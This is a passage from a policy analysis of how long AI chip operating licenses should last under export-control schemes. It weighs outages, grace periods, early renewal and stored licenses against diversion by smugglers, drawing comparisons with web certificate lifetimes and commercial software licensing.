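The same goes for an air-gapped data center, where someone has to carry the files in and out. If each batch of licenses took 45 minutes, daily licenses would take 274 hours of work a year, including nights and weekends, and 30-day licenses would take nine.

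### Isolated failures

Suppose a company runs 100,000 chips, and one renewal in a million fails and stays broken until the license runs out. Perhaps a technician replaced a chip and nobody sent the new device ID to the issuer. The expected number of lapses is

lapses per year = chips × failure rate × 365 ÷ (D − m).

| Term | Time left to fix a failed renewal | Renewals per chip per year | Lapses per year among 100,000 chips |
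|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 8 hours | 548 | 55 |
| 7 days | 2.3 days | 78 | 8 |
| 30 days | 10 days | 18 | 2 |
| 90 days | 30 days | 6 | 0.6 |
| 365 days | 122 days | 1.5 | 0.15 |

The table probably understates the risk of short terms, because it uses the same failure rate for all of them. A longer margin before expiry gives staff more time to fix a failed renewal. If one renewal in 10,000 failed at first and every repair took 24 hours, daily licenses would cause about 5,500 lapses a year, while terms of a week or more would cause none.

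Web operators are about to face the same problem. Ristić (2026) calculated in *Get Ready for Seven-Day Certificates* that a site that replaces its 47-day certificates after 30 days has about two weeks to fix a failure. If it replaces seven-day certificates after four days, it has three days, or about one if the failure happens on a weekend.

The margin also helps only if somebody notices the failure. The certificate authority Certainly let the certificates on its own test websites expire on June 8, 2026, and visitors received expired certificates for 23 days. According to djeffery's incident report filed with Mozilla, *Certainly*, a change in outside software had broken the renewals, and a monitoring error had suppressed the alert. People would notice a stopped chip sooner than an expired certificate on a test page. But a similar software fault could affect every chip at a site, so an average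 of 55 lapses a year might mean about one a week or 550 at once every ten years.

### How one lapse can halt a training job

A license lapse matters little if the chip was answering users' questions, since other chips can take over. Training is more fragile because developers split the training of a large model among thousands of chips, which must exchange results after each short step before starting the next. If one chip stops, the others have to wait. The operator then has to replace the chip, reload the last saved copy of the model and repeat the work done since that save.

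Suppose one chip's license lapses and a job running on 10,000 H100s loses half an hour as a result. At the October 2026 rent of $2.82 per chip per hour, the lapse wastes about $14,100 of computing time, of which the lapsed chip accounts for only $1.41.

However, developers already deal with many more interruptions than licensing would add. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* gives a rate of 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. At that rate, 100,000 chips in eight-chip servers would have about 29 interruptions a day, or 10,500 a year, so another 55 from licensing would be an increase of half a percent. A developer with that many chips can't halt all of them 29 times a day, so it has to keep most of the job running after a failure. If renewals really fail only one time in a million, isolated lapses are a weak argument against daily licenses.

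### When the issuer goes down

Suppose the issuer can't sign any licenses for a time T. The share of chips whose licenses lapse depends on how much time each chip's license has left when the outage begins.

1. A chip has D days left just after renewing and renews again when it has m days left. If renewals are evenly spread, a chip's remaining time is equally likely to be anywhere between m and D.
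2. During the outage, no chip can renew. A chip lapses if its remaining time plus any grace period, g, is less than T. In other words, it lapses if its remaining time is less than T − g.
3. The full range of remaining times is D − m days wide. The part of that range in which chips lapse is T − g − m days wide.

The share of chips that lapse is therefore

(T − m − g) ÷ (D − m).

If the result is below zero, no chips lapse, and if it is above one, all of them do.

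For a three-day outage with no grace period, the formula gives four for daily licenses, so every chip stops, the first after eight hours and the last after 24. With seven-day licenses, the margin is 2⅓ days, and the formula gives ⅔ ÷ 4⅔, so about 14 percent of chips stop. With 30-day licenses, the margin is ten days and no chip stops. The shortest term that would keep every chip running is nine days, because its margin, a third of the term, is three days.

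The difference in lost work is even larger, because chips with short licenses stop earlier in the outage. At a site with 10,000 H100s, daily licenses would leave each chip idle for an average of 56 hours, costing about $1.6 million in rent in total. With seven-day licenses, about 1,430 chips would be idle for an average of eight hours, costing about $32,000.

The formula leaves out chips that restart, which need a new license in Petrie's 2025 design however long their license term. If every interruption involved cutting the power, about nine of the site's 1,250 servers, or 70 chips, would need new licenses during a three-day outage at the same interruption rate as before.

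### Why expiry dates should differ

A data center that opens a new hall might license every chip in it on the same day, or a law might make all licenses expire on December 31. The chips would then all have the same time left on their licenses, so an outage would stop either all of them or none.

The formula then gives the probability that an outage starting at a random time stops every chip. With seven-day licenses and a three-day outage, the owner has a 14 percent chance of losing all 10,000 chips, rather than a certain loss of about 1,430. The average loss is the same, but a company that can cope with losing a seventh of its chips may not be able to cope with losing all of them.

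Shared dates also put a heavier load on the issuer. If a million chips renew evenly over 20 days, the issuer receives about one request every two seconds. If they all renew within an hour, it receives 278 a second. In Petrie's 2025 design, each request could need 1,000 signatures or more.

Spreading expiry dates across individual chips can make training jobs more likely to be interrupted. If 14 percent of chips stop at random, a job that needs 30 chips has a 99 percent chance of losing at least one. If all 30 have the same expiry date, the chance falls to 14 percent. It is probably best to give chips in the same job the same date and to spread the dates across jobs. Operators move chips between jobs, so they would need some control over when each chip renews.

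### How long issuers have been down

Let's Encrypt has published exact times for two complete outages. The longer one began at 18:35 UTC on July 21, 2025, and lasted seven hours and 47 minutes, according to *2025.07.21 Complete API outage* (2025). An upgrade had broken the servers that look up internet addresses, and engineers struggled to find the fault because it had also affected their monitoring tools. *2025.12.16 ACME API Outage* (2025) describes the shorter one, which lasted 45 minutes and hit both production data centers after staff misapplied a network setting.

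With daily licenses and an eight-hour margin, chips would have kept running through the July outage with 13 minutes to spare. If their owners had renewed only at expiry, about a third of the chips would have stopped.

Some customers could get certificates again after about two and a half hours, because Let's Encrypt had recently confirmed that they controlled their domains and didn't need to check again. An issuer of chip licenses could likewise renew them for a while based on an earlier location check. If it required a new check for every renewal, a failure of the location servers would block renewals even when the signing system worked. Google Trust Services, Google's certificate authority, had a similar problem in November 2023, when an outside fault in the public logs it depends on disrupted its issuance.

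Issuers also sometimes stop issuing on purpose. In May 2026, Let's Encrypt found that some of its own certificates lacked a required field and disabled issuance while it fixed the problem (Let's Encrypt, *2026.05.08 Gen Y Cross-Certified Subordinate CAs missing serverAuth EKU*, 2026). Google Trust Services reported in February that an incident would force it to halt issuance. An issuer of chip licenses that found it had been licensing a smuggler might also want to halt issuance until it knew how many other mistakes it had made.

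About eight hours is therefore a reasonable T for a serious technical fault at a well-run issuer. A government office with a small staff might take longer, especially over a weekend, as might any issuer that had to investigate a break-in. Three days allows for these cases, but it is a planning assumption rather than an observed outage length. The next table shows the share of chips whose licenses would lapse in outages of several lengths, with no grace period.

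| Length of outage | 1-day term | 7-day term | 30-day term | 90-day term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 hours 47 minutes | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 day | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 days | 100% | 14% | 0% | 0% |
| 7 days | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 14 days | 100% | 100% | 20% | 0% |
| 30 days | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

In the worst outage, the chips would be permanently disabled. Petrie warned that this would happen if an attacker destroyed every copy of the signing keys, and recommended keeping encrypted backups in several places. Requiring several regulators to sign each license protects against a stolen key but can make outages more common. If three regulators must all sign and each is down for eight hours a year at different times, chips can't renew for a total of 24 hours a year. If any two of the three are enough, those outages block no renewals.

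### Sites that lose or lack a network connection

An outage at the owner's end affects one site the way an issuer outage affects every site. Petrie wanted licenses to last for days so that a satellite link or a courier could deliver new ones before the old ones expired.

Petrie gives no delivery times, so suppose a courier takes two days each way and the issuer needs one day to process the request. In the 2025 design, the courier must carry the chips' random numbers to the issuer and then bring the licenses back, so renewal takes five days. If the courier leaves when a third of the term remains, the term must be at least 15 days.

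An air-gapped site could manage with a shorter term by sending the courier earlier. A security block generates its next random number as soon as it accepts a license, so the courier could leave again the same day. With a five-day trip, seven-day licenses would then work with two days to spare, though the site would need 52 trips a year. Daily licenses would not work, because each block has only one random number waiting for a license at a time. Each trip would bring back a license for one day, and the chips would sit idle for the other four.

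A satellite link would cut delivery time to seconds. But operators who keep a site offline for secrecy may not want one, and a courier may be their only option.

### How web certificates became shorter

The first version of the industry's rules let web certificates last up to 60 months. In 2020, certificate authorities refused to accept shorter lifetimes voluntarily, so Apple imposed a limit of 398 days, according to Ristić. The next reduction came in April 2025, when the CA/Browser Forum, where certificate authorities and browser makers agree on rules, voted to cut the maximum to 47 days. *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) records 25 certificate authorities in favor, none against and five abstaining. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla all voted yes.

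The limit on certificate lifetimes is falling in stages, and DigiCert, a large certificate authority, lists the dates. Let's Encrypt is moving faster, and its December 2025 post *Decreasing Certificate Lifetimes to 45 Days* gives its schedule.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| March 15, 2026 | Industry maximum falls from 398 days to 200 |
| May 13, 2026 | Let's Encrypt's optional 45-day certificates |
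| February 10, 2027 | Let's Encrypt's default falls from 90 days to 64 |
| March 15, 2027 | Industry maximum falls to 100 days |
| February 16, 2028 | Let's Encrypt's default falls to 45 days |
| March 15, 2029 | Industry maximum falls to 47 days |

Let's Encrypt (2026) confirmed that its optional 45-day certificates arrived in May as planned. Its six-day certificates, which last 160 hours, had become generally available on January 15, 2026. These are also optional, and McPherrin (2026) wrote in *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available* that Let's Encrypt had no plan to make them the default because not every customer has fully automated its renewals.

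Even shorter limits may become mandatory for a new kind of certificate designed to resist quantum computers. Ristić reported in September 2026 that Apple plans to cap these certificates' lifetimes at seven days and that Chrome's draft policy expects the main issuers to do the same.

Most of the forum's reasons would also apply to chips. Information about a certificate holder goes out of date, and a certificate issued in error does less damage if it expires sooner. The forum also distrusted revocation, in which the issuer tells browsers to reject a certificate before it expires. This is the web's version of sending a chip an "off" signal. Revocation depends on several parties acting in time, and browsers can't always reach the servers that list revoked certificates. By contrast, the forum called the enforcement of expiry dates "incredibly reliable".

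The forum also shortened how long a certificate authority can rely on an old check. By 2029, an authority will have to confirm control of a domain again after ten days, instead of 398. Let's Encrypt will reduce its period from 30 days to seven hours by 2028. Frequent renewals will therefore bring new evidence, but fewer customers will be able to keep renewing on old checks during an outage like the one in July 2025.

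Short terms also make it easier to change the rules. On December 3, 2026, Google announced in *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) that Chrome would stop trusting certificates issued under a common type of signing key on March 15, 2027. Hurst (2026) found in *Why your CA is about to have a busy December* that about 23 percent of unexpired certificates depend on such keys, but that nearly all of them will expire before the deadline. Most sites will switch at an ordinary renewal without noticing.

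A chip issuer could introduce new firmware requirements in the same way. Replacing a weak signing key would be harder, because Petrie's 2025 design wires the issuer's public key permanently into the chip. The design also uses ECDSA, the same general signature method as the keys that Chrome is dropping. These are good reasons to follow Petrie's advice to include blocks that use other signature methods.

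### Operators' objections and automation

Some website administrators objected that shorter terms would overload issuers and that an outage of a few hours could leave much of the web with expired certificates. Neither seems likely with 47-day certificates. A certificate renewed with a third of its life left has almost 16 days to spare, about 48 times as long as the July 2025 outage. Even a six-day certificate renewed halfway through has 80 hours left. The objection would be much stronger against one-day certificates.

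A better objection is that many organizations still renew by hand. According to its *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*, Let's Encrypt originally chose a 90-day certificate lifetime because it was short enough to encourage automation but long enough for manual renewal. It now advises against renewing by hand.

Automation can break when the term changes. Let's Encrypt warned that programs set to renew every 60 days will fail once certificates last only 45. A data center with the same fault would lose the use of all its chips from day 45 to day 60. The issuer can address this by telling the software when to renew. Let's Encrypt already offers this, and used it in May 2026 to request early renewal of certificates affected by its mistake.

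Automated renewal can also require access to sensitive systems, because the software may have to change a site's settings to prove control of its domain. Let's Encrypt is helping to develop a method that lets the site's owner set up a permanent record once instead. Operators of air-gapped data centers would welcome something as simple, but a permanent record can't show that a chip hasn't moved.

### Results so far

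Certificates with shorter terms are less likely to be renewed late. CertObserver measured how often a certificate's replacement appeared only in the first five days after expiry. Among certificates that expired in May 2026, this happened to 6.0 percent of those with terms of 360 to 398 days and 0.4 percent of those with terms of 90 to 100 days. A site that replaces a 90-day certificate every 60 days renews about six times a year, so its yearly risk of a late renewal is about 2.4 percent, still well below that of a site with a one-year certificate.

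The likely reason is automation, as CertObserver suggested, rather than the shorter term itself. Certificates with terms of 101 to 200 days were also renewed late 6.0 percent of the time, so customers who chose them had more late renewals per year than those with one-year certificates. Data centers might also have more late renewals per year if they had to renew twice as often without better software.

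The data has other limits. Public logs show when an authority issued a certificate, not whether a site was using it, and CertObserver found no matching replacement for 27.7 percent of the certificates. Certificates with terms of up to seven days had a late rate of 3.7 percent, almost entirely because of one-day certificates for a single security product. It is also too early to judge the compulsory reductions, because a 200-day certificate issued on the first day of the new limit expired in October 2026, months after the period CertObserver studied.

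Still, the late-renewal rate for 90-day certificates is 4,000 times the one-in-a-million failure rate assumed earlier for chips. If 0.4 percent of renewals failed, a company with 100,000 chips would have about 600 lapses a day with daily licenses and 20 a day with 30-day licenses. A data center would surely take more care than the average website, since many websites are half abandoned, but it would need to be thousands of times more reliable for lapses to be rare with daily licenses.

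In a survey by DigiCert (2026), more than a third of organizations had suffered an outage from an expired certificate in the past year. Nearly three quarters reported at least five hours of certificate-related downtime, and one in five reported 25 hours or more. DigiCert sells tools to prevent such outages, so it has an interest in making them look common.

### Where the comparison fails

Website owners generally want the certificate system to work because it protects their visitors from impostors. Visitors' browsers, which the owner does not control, enforce the expiry date. A chip's lock, however, has to work against the person who owns the chip and can open its case. Experience with web certificates is therefore useful for estimating the burden on honest operators, but not very useful for judging whether short license terms would stop a smuggler.

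Websites can also leave a certificate authority that is offline, slow or unreasonable, because browsers accept certificates from dozens of them. On May 31, 2026, some customers of Cloudflare, which runs a large network that delivers websites, had connection problems with certificates from Let's Encrypt. Cloudflare advised them to switch to another authority while it worked on a fix, and reported the problem solved about five and a half hours after its first notice (Cloudflare's *Issues with TLS certificates using Lets Encrypt CA* (2026)).

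A chip would accept licenses only from issuers whose public keys it already holds. Its maker could build in a backup issuer's public key, but if that issuer could sign licenses alone, thieves would have a second private key to steal and smugglers would have a second issuer to deceive. The two issuers would also need to share their lists of refused chips, or a reseller turned down by one could apply to the other.

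## Grace periods, early renewal and stored licenses

When a renewal fails, a lawful chip can keep running on the time left on its license, on a spare license or during a grace period after expiry. The same buffers may also keep a diverted chip running.

| Buffer | Extra outage time for a lawful owner | Extra maximum use for a diverter |
|---|---|---|
| Renewal margin (m): time left on a license when the owner normally gets the next one | m | None if the new license replaces the old one, otherwise m |
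| Grace period (g): time after expiry during which the chip still runs | g | g |
| Stored licenses (S): valid, unused licenses beyond the current one, each with a term of D | S × D | S × D, if the diverter has the files |

### Why unconditional grace is a longer license

Suppose an issuer signs 7-day licenses and lets every chip run for another seven days after expiry. A thief who takes a chip just after a renewal can use it for up to 14 days, the same as with a 14-day license and no grace period. In both cases, a lawful owner who renews every seven days always has at least seven days left on each chip. A 7-day license with one spare 7-day license gives the same result.

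This follows from a simple rule. Let U be the longest a chip can run without contact just after a renewal, and let i be the time between renewals. The worst moment for an outage to begin is just before a renewal, when the chip has U − i days left. Therefore:

longest outage without a lapse = U − i.

U, including any part of it called a grace period, is also the longest a diverted chip can run once the issuer starts refusing it new licenses. For a given U, an owner can survive longer outages only by renewing more often.

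Owners may renew earlier with a grace period because they treat the expiry date as a deadline. An owner with a 7-day license and a week's grace would probably renew by day 7, while an owner with a 14-day license might wait until day 13. But the issuer can also get early renewals on a 14-day license by telling renewal software when to renew, as Let's Encrypt does for web certificates. With a week's grace, a government that advertises 7-day licenses might also forget that a thief can get 14 days of use from a stolen accelerator.

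### Early renewal

A 30-day license renewed on day 20 always has at least ten days left, so a ten-day outage doesn't stop any chips even without a grace period. Renewing this early means about 18 renewals a year instead of 12, and a thief can use a stolen chip for longer on average.

The longest a thief could use the chip stays at 30 days only if the new license replaces the old one. In both of Petrie's designs, it would be 40 days. The 2025 design adds the two allowances together. In the 2024 design, a running chip looks for another license only when the current one runs out, so a license obtained ten days early is stored until then. The issuer could bring the total back to 30 days by signing a 20-day top-up on day 20.

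Microsoft has Windows computers on company networks renew much earlier. According to Microsoft's *Key Management Services (KMS) activation planning*, an activation lasts 180 days, but computers try to renew it every seven days by default, and each successful renewal restarts the 180 days. A company's activation server could therefore be down for 173 days before any computer on that schedule lost its activation.

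A chip issuer could use the same approach with shorter periods, such as a 30-day license renewed every week. If each check again has an independent 10 percent chance of exposing a resold chip, renewing weekly instead of at expiry cuts the average time the chip keeps working from 285 days to about 90. Those 90 days consist of about 67 days before a check exposes the chip and the 23 days then left on its license.

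Weekly renewal of a 30-day license would also protect lawful owners against outages of up to 23 days. A 7-day license renewed at expiry would cut the reseller's average to 67 days but give lawful owners no such protection. With the 30-day license, though, a burglar could get 30 days instead of seven, and renewing it weekly requires the issuer to make four times as many checks as renewing it at expiry. Since resellers account for most of the known smuggling, weekly renewal of a 30-day license looks like a good tradeoff if the issuer can handle the checks.

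Early renewal also gives a warning. If a chip misses its renewal on day 20, the owner has ten days to find out why before the chip stops working. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* applies the same idea to countries that lock their chips into agreed rules for a fixed period. Each country would renew its commitment some time before the old commitment ended, so the others would have notice if a country seemed likely to drop out.

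In both of Petrie's designs, a renewal margin doesn't protect a chip that loses power, since the margin disappears too.

### Conditions that could make grace different

A grace period is more useful than a longer license if it helps diverted chips less than lawful ones. Issuers could try to ensure this by attaching several conditions to the grace period.

An alarm at expiry catches renewals that fail without anyone noticing, such as the fault behind Certainly's expired certificates. A thief can ignore the alarm, so it doesn't shorten the time they can use a stolen chip. An alarm during the renewal margin would be better for a lawful owner because it would come sooner. An alarm helps with enforcement only if it has consequences. For example, the issuer could require any chip that has entered its grace period to pass an extra location check before it gets another license.

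Reduced function helps with any kind of failure, but only for some work. A chip running at a fifth of its normal speed can still save its data and answer some users' questions, but in a training job it would slow down thousands of other chips.

Another option is to restrict new work instead of speed. Azure Local, Microsoft's software for running cloud services on a customer's own hardware, must contact Microsoft's cloud at least once every 30 days. If it doesn't, existing virtual machines keep running but the customer can't create new ones, according to the *Azure Local FAQ*. An AI chip with a similar rule could finish its current job but not start another.

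This rule would treat thieves and lawful owners differently, because a thief has to unplug a chip to take it. The stolen chip would restart with no current job, while a chip that stayed on in a lawful data center would keep running its job during the outage. But the rule would not stop a data center from secretly renting out chips that never move, and owners might disguise new work as part of an old job.

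A simpler condition is that the grace period ends when the chip loses power. Otherwise, a thief whose license ended when the chip was unplugged could still use the grace period. This would still protect lawful owners from issuer and network outages, but not from power cuts.

An issuer could also limit how often a chip can use its grace period, perhaps to three times in its life. This would allow for rare failures while preventing owners from treating grace as part of the normal term. Without a limit, an owner with 7-day licenses and a 7-day grace period could renew every 14 days and halve the number of checks. The limit would not stop a thief from using a grace period left on a stolen chip. The chip would also have to require a new license between grace periods, or the thief could use all three in a row.

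Counting grace periods on the chip would use up scarce write-once memory. Instead, the issuer could write a grace period into each license and shorten it for owners who are often late. This would also let the issuer excuse delays it caused.

With a signed emergency extension, chips get extra time only when the issuer declares an emergency. A thief normally gets no time beyond the license, and even in an emergency the issuer can exclude chips it knows are missing. The extension covers failures in the parts of the renewal process that it skips. If the location servers go down, the issuer can extend licenses without a location check. If the main signing server fails, staff can sign with a backup key at another site.

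The extension still has to reach the chip, so it fails if the delivery channel is down too. A data center that has lost its only network link can't download an extension or an ordinary license, and would need enough margin to wait for a courier.

The easiest extension to deliver would be a single file that worked on every chip, because the issuer could post it online for anyone to copy, but thieves could copy it too. The file would also not work in Petrie's 2025 design, where an extension would require the same two-way exchange as a normal renewal.

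Some chips might have a second deadline. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a security processor that would block the AI chip unless the owner regularly installed a firmware update, perhaps every three months. Extending the operating license would not help a chip that had missed its update, so the issuer would have to extend the update deadline too.

### Baseline rulesets

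Under the same proposal, a chip whose operating license had expired could keep working at reduced function under a baseline ruleset, which lists the computations it will always allow. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* compares the ruleset to a "bill of rights" because it limits how much an issuer can take away from an owner by refusing a license.

The baseline could allow any work on a cluster too small to do anything very dangerous. The chips would have to verify the cluster's size and make sure its outside connection was too slow for it to form part of a larger cluster. The baseline could also allow workloads that authorities had signed as safe, such as running a certain AI model with its safeguards on or a common scientific simulation.

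Unlike a grace period, the baseline never expires. During a long outage or a dispute with the issuer, a lawful owner could keep serving an approved model to customers, although a large training run would stop. If authorities approved most popular models, many data centers might not need operating licenses. Owners would then apply mainly for chips used for development. This would greatly reduce the number of renewals and the damage from an issuer outage.

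A smuggled chip would get the same permanent rights. Its new owner could run approved models for the rest of the chip's life and sell the output. A short license term would still hinder the training of new models, but it would do less to lower the black-market price of chips that buyers want for running existing models.

Mistakes in the baseline would also be hard to correct, because the issuer can't reliably force an owner to update it. A loophole might remain open on some chips indefinitely. Permanently approving a model is similarly risky, because people may discover how to misuse it only long after its release.

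### Stored licenses and stockpiling

Stored licenses cover some failures that early renewal doesn't. In Petrie's 2024 design, a chip that loses power can restart on a spare license without contacting anyone. Several short licenses can also replace one long one. If an air-gapped site receives five 7-day licenses per chip at a time, it needs a courier only every five weeks. A restart at a random time then wastes 3.5 days on average, compared with 17.5 days for a single 35-day license. However, using five licenses instead of one adds five times as many entries to the chip's permanent record of used licenses.

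Each license is a file that works on only one chip, so the owner can keep spare licenses on a separate server until the chip needs them. This keeps the spares from a burglar who takes only the chip, who would get all of them if they were already loaded on it. Separate storage doesn't stop a dishonest reseller, who can supply the files wherever they are kept.

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, warned that owners could stockpile licenses and keep running their chips after regulators halted new approvals. Stockpiling is easiest for chips that are often switched off. If the issuer sends a chip in storage enough clock cycles each week to run for seven days, the chip will have about a year of running time saved up after a year. Licenses tied to fixed calendar dates would avoid this.

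Petrie's countermeasure is to require an attestation that the chip has used its old licenses before the issuer grants more. This is easy to check because each license has a higher number than the last. If the issuer has signed licenses 1 to 12 and the chip reports that the highest number it has used is 10, the owner has at most two unused licenses. The owner can't skip ahead to number 12 and save number 11 for later, because the chip rejects any number lower than one it has already used.

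The issuer can therefore cap S at one or two. This limits how long owners could hold out against a halt, but it doesn't expose a reseller, because a chip in a forbidden country can report its used licenses just as accurately as one at the approved site.

Licenses tied to a fresh random number are much harder to store. In Petrie's 2025 design, a security block has only one outstanding number at a time, so an owner can't collect a year of licenses in advance. However, unused allowance can build up inside the block. A "daily" license covers a day of heavy use, so a chip that works at half that rate uses only half of its allowance each day. After 60 days of daily renewals, it would have about 30 days of heavy use saved up. The issuer could prevent this by capping the balance. Even without a cap, the whole balance disappears when the power goes off, so it's of little use to a thief.

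### Terms and grace rules in existing products

Commercial software already uses many of these buffers. Nvidia's *Virtual GPU Client Licensing User Guide* covers software that lets several virtual machines share a GPU. This software is the closest of these products to an AI chip license, although its limits are in software and are usually meant to make customers pay.

| Product | Term and renewal | After a missed renewal |
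|---|---|---|
| Nvidia virtual GPU software | One day by default, adjustable from ten minutes to seven days | Warning at expiry; staged loss of function without a license |
| Windows volume activation (KMS) | 180 days, with a renewal attempt every seven days | Activation ends 180 days after the last renewal |
| Azure Local | Contact at least once every 30 days | Existing virtual machines run, but the customer can't create new ones |

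In Nvidia's system, a virtual machine that starts without a license runs at full capability for 20 minutes. The software then limits graphics to 15 frames a second and slows programs that use CUDA, Nvidia's platform for running general computations on GPUs. After 24 hours, CUDA stops working. Full capability returns as soon as the machine gets a license.

The 20-minute grace period is sensible for a paying customer whose license server is slow to start. But it begins when the virtual machine starts, so someone without a license could apparently get another 20 minutes by restarting the machine. To prevent this, an AI chip would need to keep a record of the grace time it has used, even after a restart, or allow no grace after restarting.

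Some products also have a plain grace period. SonicWall's *Network Security Manager 4.3 On-Premises Administration Guide* describes 45 days of full function with a warning message, after which customers can view the system but no longer manage their firewalls. An older Microsoft page on volume activation describes another 30 days of grace after the 180 days, which the current planning guide doesn't mention. Few honest customers would need those extra 30 days, because they already have 173 days of margin.

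Nvidia also lets customers run a license server inside their own data center, with no connection to Nvidia. Administrators download licenses from Nvidia's website and load them onto the server by hand. According to Nvidia's guide, the server's license file is valid for three years in current versions, and up to nine servers can back each other up. The virtual machines can therefore keep renewing their licenses every day even if Nvidia's service is down for months.

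A local server for AI chips would work well against burglars who left it behind, since a stolen chip might have only a day's license. But a reseller could move the server along with the chips, or keep it running and forward the licenses. With the same three-year file, the chips might then keep running for up to three years. The supply of licenses on the local server needs its own limit, because to the issuer it amounts to one large store of spare licenses.

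### A 14-day outage under each buffer

Suppose an issuer can't sign licenses for 14 days, and a site has 10,000 H100s with evenly spread renewal dates. Each arrangement in the table lets a diverted chip run for at most 30 days after the issuer starts refusing to license it. The table assumes that chips stay on, that an early renewal restores the full 30 days, and that the owner replaces a stored license as soon as the chip starts using it.

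| Arrangement | Days between renewals | Longest outage without a lapse | Lawful chips that stop | Average use after refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30-day license renewed at expiry | 30 | 0 days | 4,667 | 15 days |
| 30-day license renewed on day 20 | 20 | 10 days | 2,000 | 20 days |
| 20-day license with 10 days' grace, renewed at expiry | 20 | 10 days | 2,000 | 20 days |
| 15-day license with one spare | 15 | 15 days | 0 | 22.5 days |
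| 30-day license renewed every 7 days | 7 | 23 days | 0 | 26.5 days |

The second and third rows are identical because the grace period is unconditional. The stored license does better only because the owner renews every 15 days instead of every 20. A 30-day license renewed on day 15 would do equally well. The drawback of frequent renewal, shown in the last column, is that diverted chips always have plenty of operating time left when the issuer starts refusing to renew their licenses, though more frequent checks may lead the issuer to start refusing sooner.

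Stored licenses would handle restarts better than early renewal. At the interruption rate used earlier, about 40 of the site's 1,250 servers, or 320 chips, would restart during the outage if every interruption cut the power. In Petrie's 2024 design, most of the restarted chips with a spare license could resume work, while those relying on early renewal would stop. If the spares were kept on a separate server, a burglar who took only the chip could also use it for at most 15 days instead of 30.

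Running chips at reduced speed after expiry loses more work here than a slightly longer license. Suppose the owner renews a 28-day license on day 20, and the chip runs at 20 percent speed for ten days after expiry. A diverter could still get at most 30 days' worth of full-speed work. During the outage no lawful chip would stop, but 3,000 would slow down, and the site would lose 7,200 chip-days of work, compared with 4,000 under a 30-day license renewed on day 20. Reduced speed would be better only if the owner cared more about keeping every chip running than about the total work done.

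An emergency extension can give diverted chips less time than ordinary grace does, but it protects lawful chips equally well only if it reaches them quickly. Suppose a 20-day license is renewed at expiry, and the issuer signs a ten-day extension only in an outage. A diverted chip that the issuer excludes from the extension gets at most 20 days instead of 30. If the extension arrives within a day, 2,000 lawful chips stop at some point, the same number as with ordinary grace, but 7,000 stop if it can't get through.

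## Comparing licenses of days, weeks and months

Nobody has made a detailed case for one license length over another. Most of the lengths in the literature are examples, or assumptions that researchers needed for another calculation, such as how much memory a chip would use.

| Source | Length | Kind of number |
|---|---|---|
| Petrie (2024) | About a week (10<sup>15</sup> clock cycles) | Sample license |
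| Petrie (2025) | "Days" | Recommendation, to leave time to restore a lost connection |
| Petrie (2025) | Half a day | Assumption for estimating whether random numbers would repeat |
| Petrie (2025) | One day | Assumption for estimating memory |
| Petrie (2025) | One month | Design choice for blocks without cryptography |
| O'Gara and colleagues (2025) | None | Open research question |
| *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) | Three months | Example, for firmware updates rather than licenses |
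| *Resourced Authority* (2026) | One "governance period" | Rule, with no number of days |

The only general recommendation is "days", made for a reason unrelated to smuggling. O'Gara and colleagues noted only that more frequent renewal "has costs and benefits from a governance perspective". Papers from 2026 haven't settled how to weigh these. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), for example, mentions periodic renewal without giving an interval, and no proposal from that year seems to recommend a specific number of days.

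### A simple cost model

A rough model can show which numbers matter most. Suppose that each renewal costs a dollars, that thieves and resellers divert a fraction λ of chips each day, and that each day of diverted use does v dollars' worth of harm. Suppose also that owners renew at expiry and that the issuer refuses a diverted chip at its next renewal, so the chip runs for an average of D/2 days. The cost per chip per day is then

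a/D + λvD/2.

A longer term means fewer renewals but more diverted use. The total is lowest where its slope is zero, which is where a/D² = λv/2. The best term is therefore

D = √(2a ÷ (λv)).

Suppose λ is 5 percent a year and v is $50, somewhat less than the $68 a day that an H100 rented for in October 2026. The best term is then about five days if a renewal costs 10 cents and about 54 days if it costs $10. A courier trip that costs $1,000 would come to 10 cents a chip at a site with 10,000 chips and $10 a chip at a site with 100.

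The best term grows with the square root of the renewal cost, so a hundredfold increase in that cost makes the best term only ten times as long. An issuer that misjudged the diversion rate by a factor of four would choose a term twice or half as long as the best one, but its total cost would be only 25 percent above the minimum. With 10-cent renewals, it would pay about $17 per chip per year instead of $13.50.

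The refusal lag matters far more than the license term. If the issuer takes a year to start refusing licenses, diverted chips do an extra $912 of harm per licensed chip per year, whatever the term. The best term stays the same, but choosing it well affects only a tiny part of the total.

The best term is shorter if the issuer finds diverted chips through renewals. If each renewal has an independent 10 percent chance of exposing a diverted chip, the best term falls from five days to about 30 hours when a renewal costs 10 cents, and from 54 days to 12 when it costs $10. However, a check good enough to expose smugglers may cost more than 10 cents.

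### What the model leaves out

Outages favor longer terms. If an outage of T days is shorter than the license term of D days, a chip that renews at expiry loses an average of T²/(2D) days of work. Like yearly renewal costs, this loss is inversely proportional to the term, so it affects the best term in the same way as a higher cost per renewal. One three-day outage a year, at $68 per lost day, is equivalent to adding 84 cents to the cost of each renewal. This raises the best term from five days to 17 if a renewal costs 10 cents, but only from 54 days to 56 if it costs $10. The increase would be smaller for owners who renew early.

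Even with that correction, the model includes only average losses and omits the extra damage when many chips stop at once. Correlated failures are therefore a reason to choose a longer term than the formula gives.

The model assumes that thieves take the same number of chips whatever the license term, so it leaves out deterrence. Deterring thieves, at least, is a reason to choose a shorter license.

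The hardest number to estimate is v. If a government thinks a day of diverted use does $5,000 of harm instead of $50, the best term becomes ten times shorter, or about 13 hours with 10-cent renewals. Harm also doesn't build up evenly. Chips training a dangerous model might do almost no harm until the model is finished, so a license that lapses a day before then prevents far more harm than one that lapses a day later.

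### Leases in computer science

Computer scientists have studied a similar problem since the 1980s. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) considers workstations that keep local copies of files from a shared server. A lease guarantees that nobody will change a file without the workstation's approval until the lease expires. Short leases require workstations to contact the server often, but if a workstation crashes while holding a long lease, anyone who wants to change the file may have a long wait.

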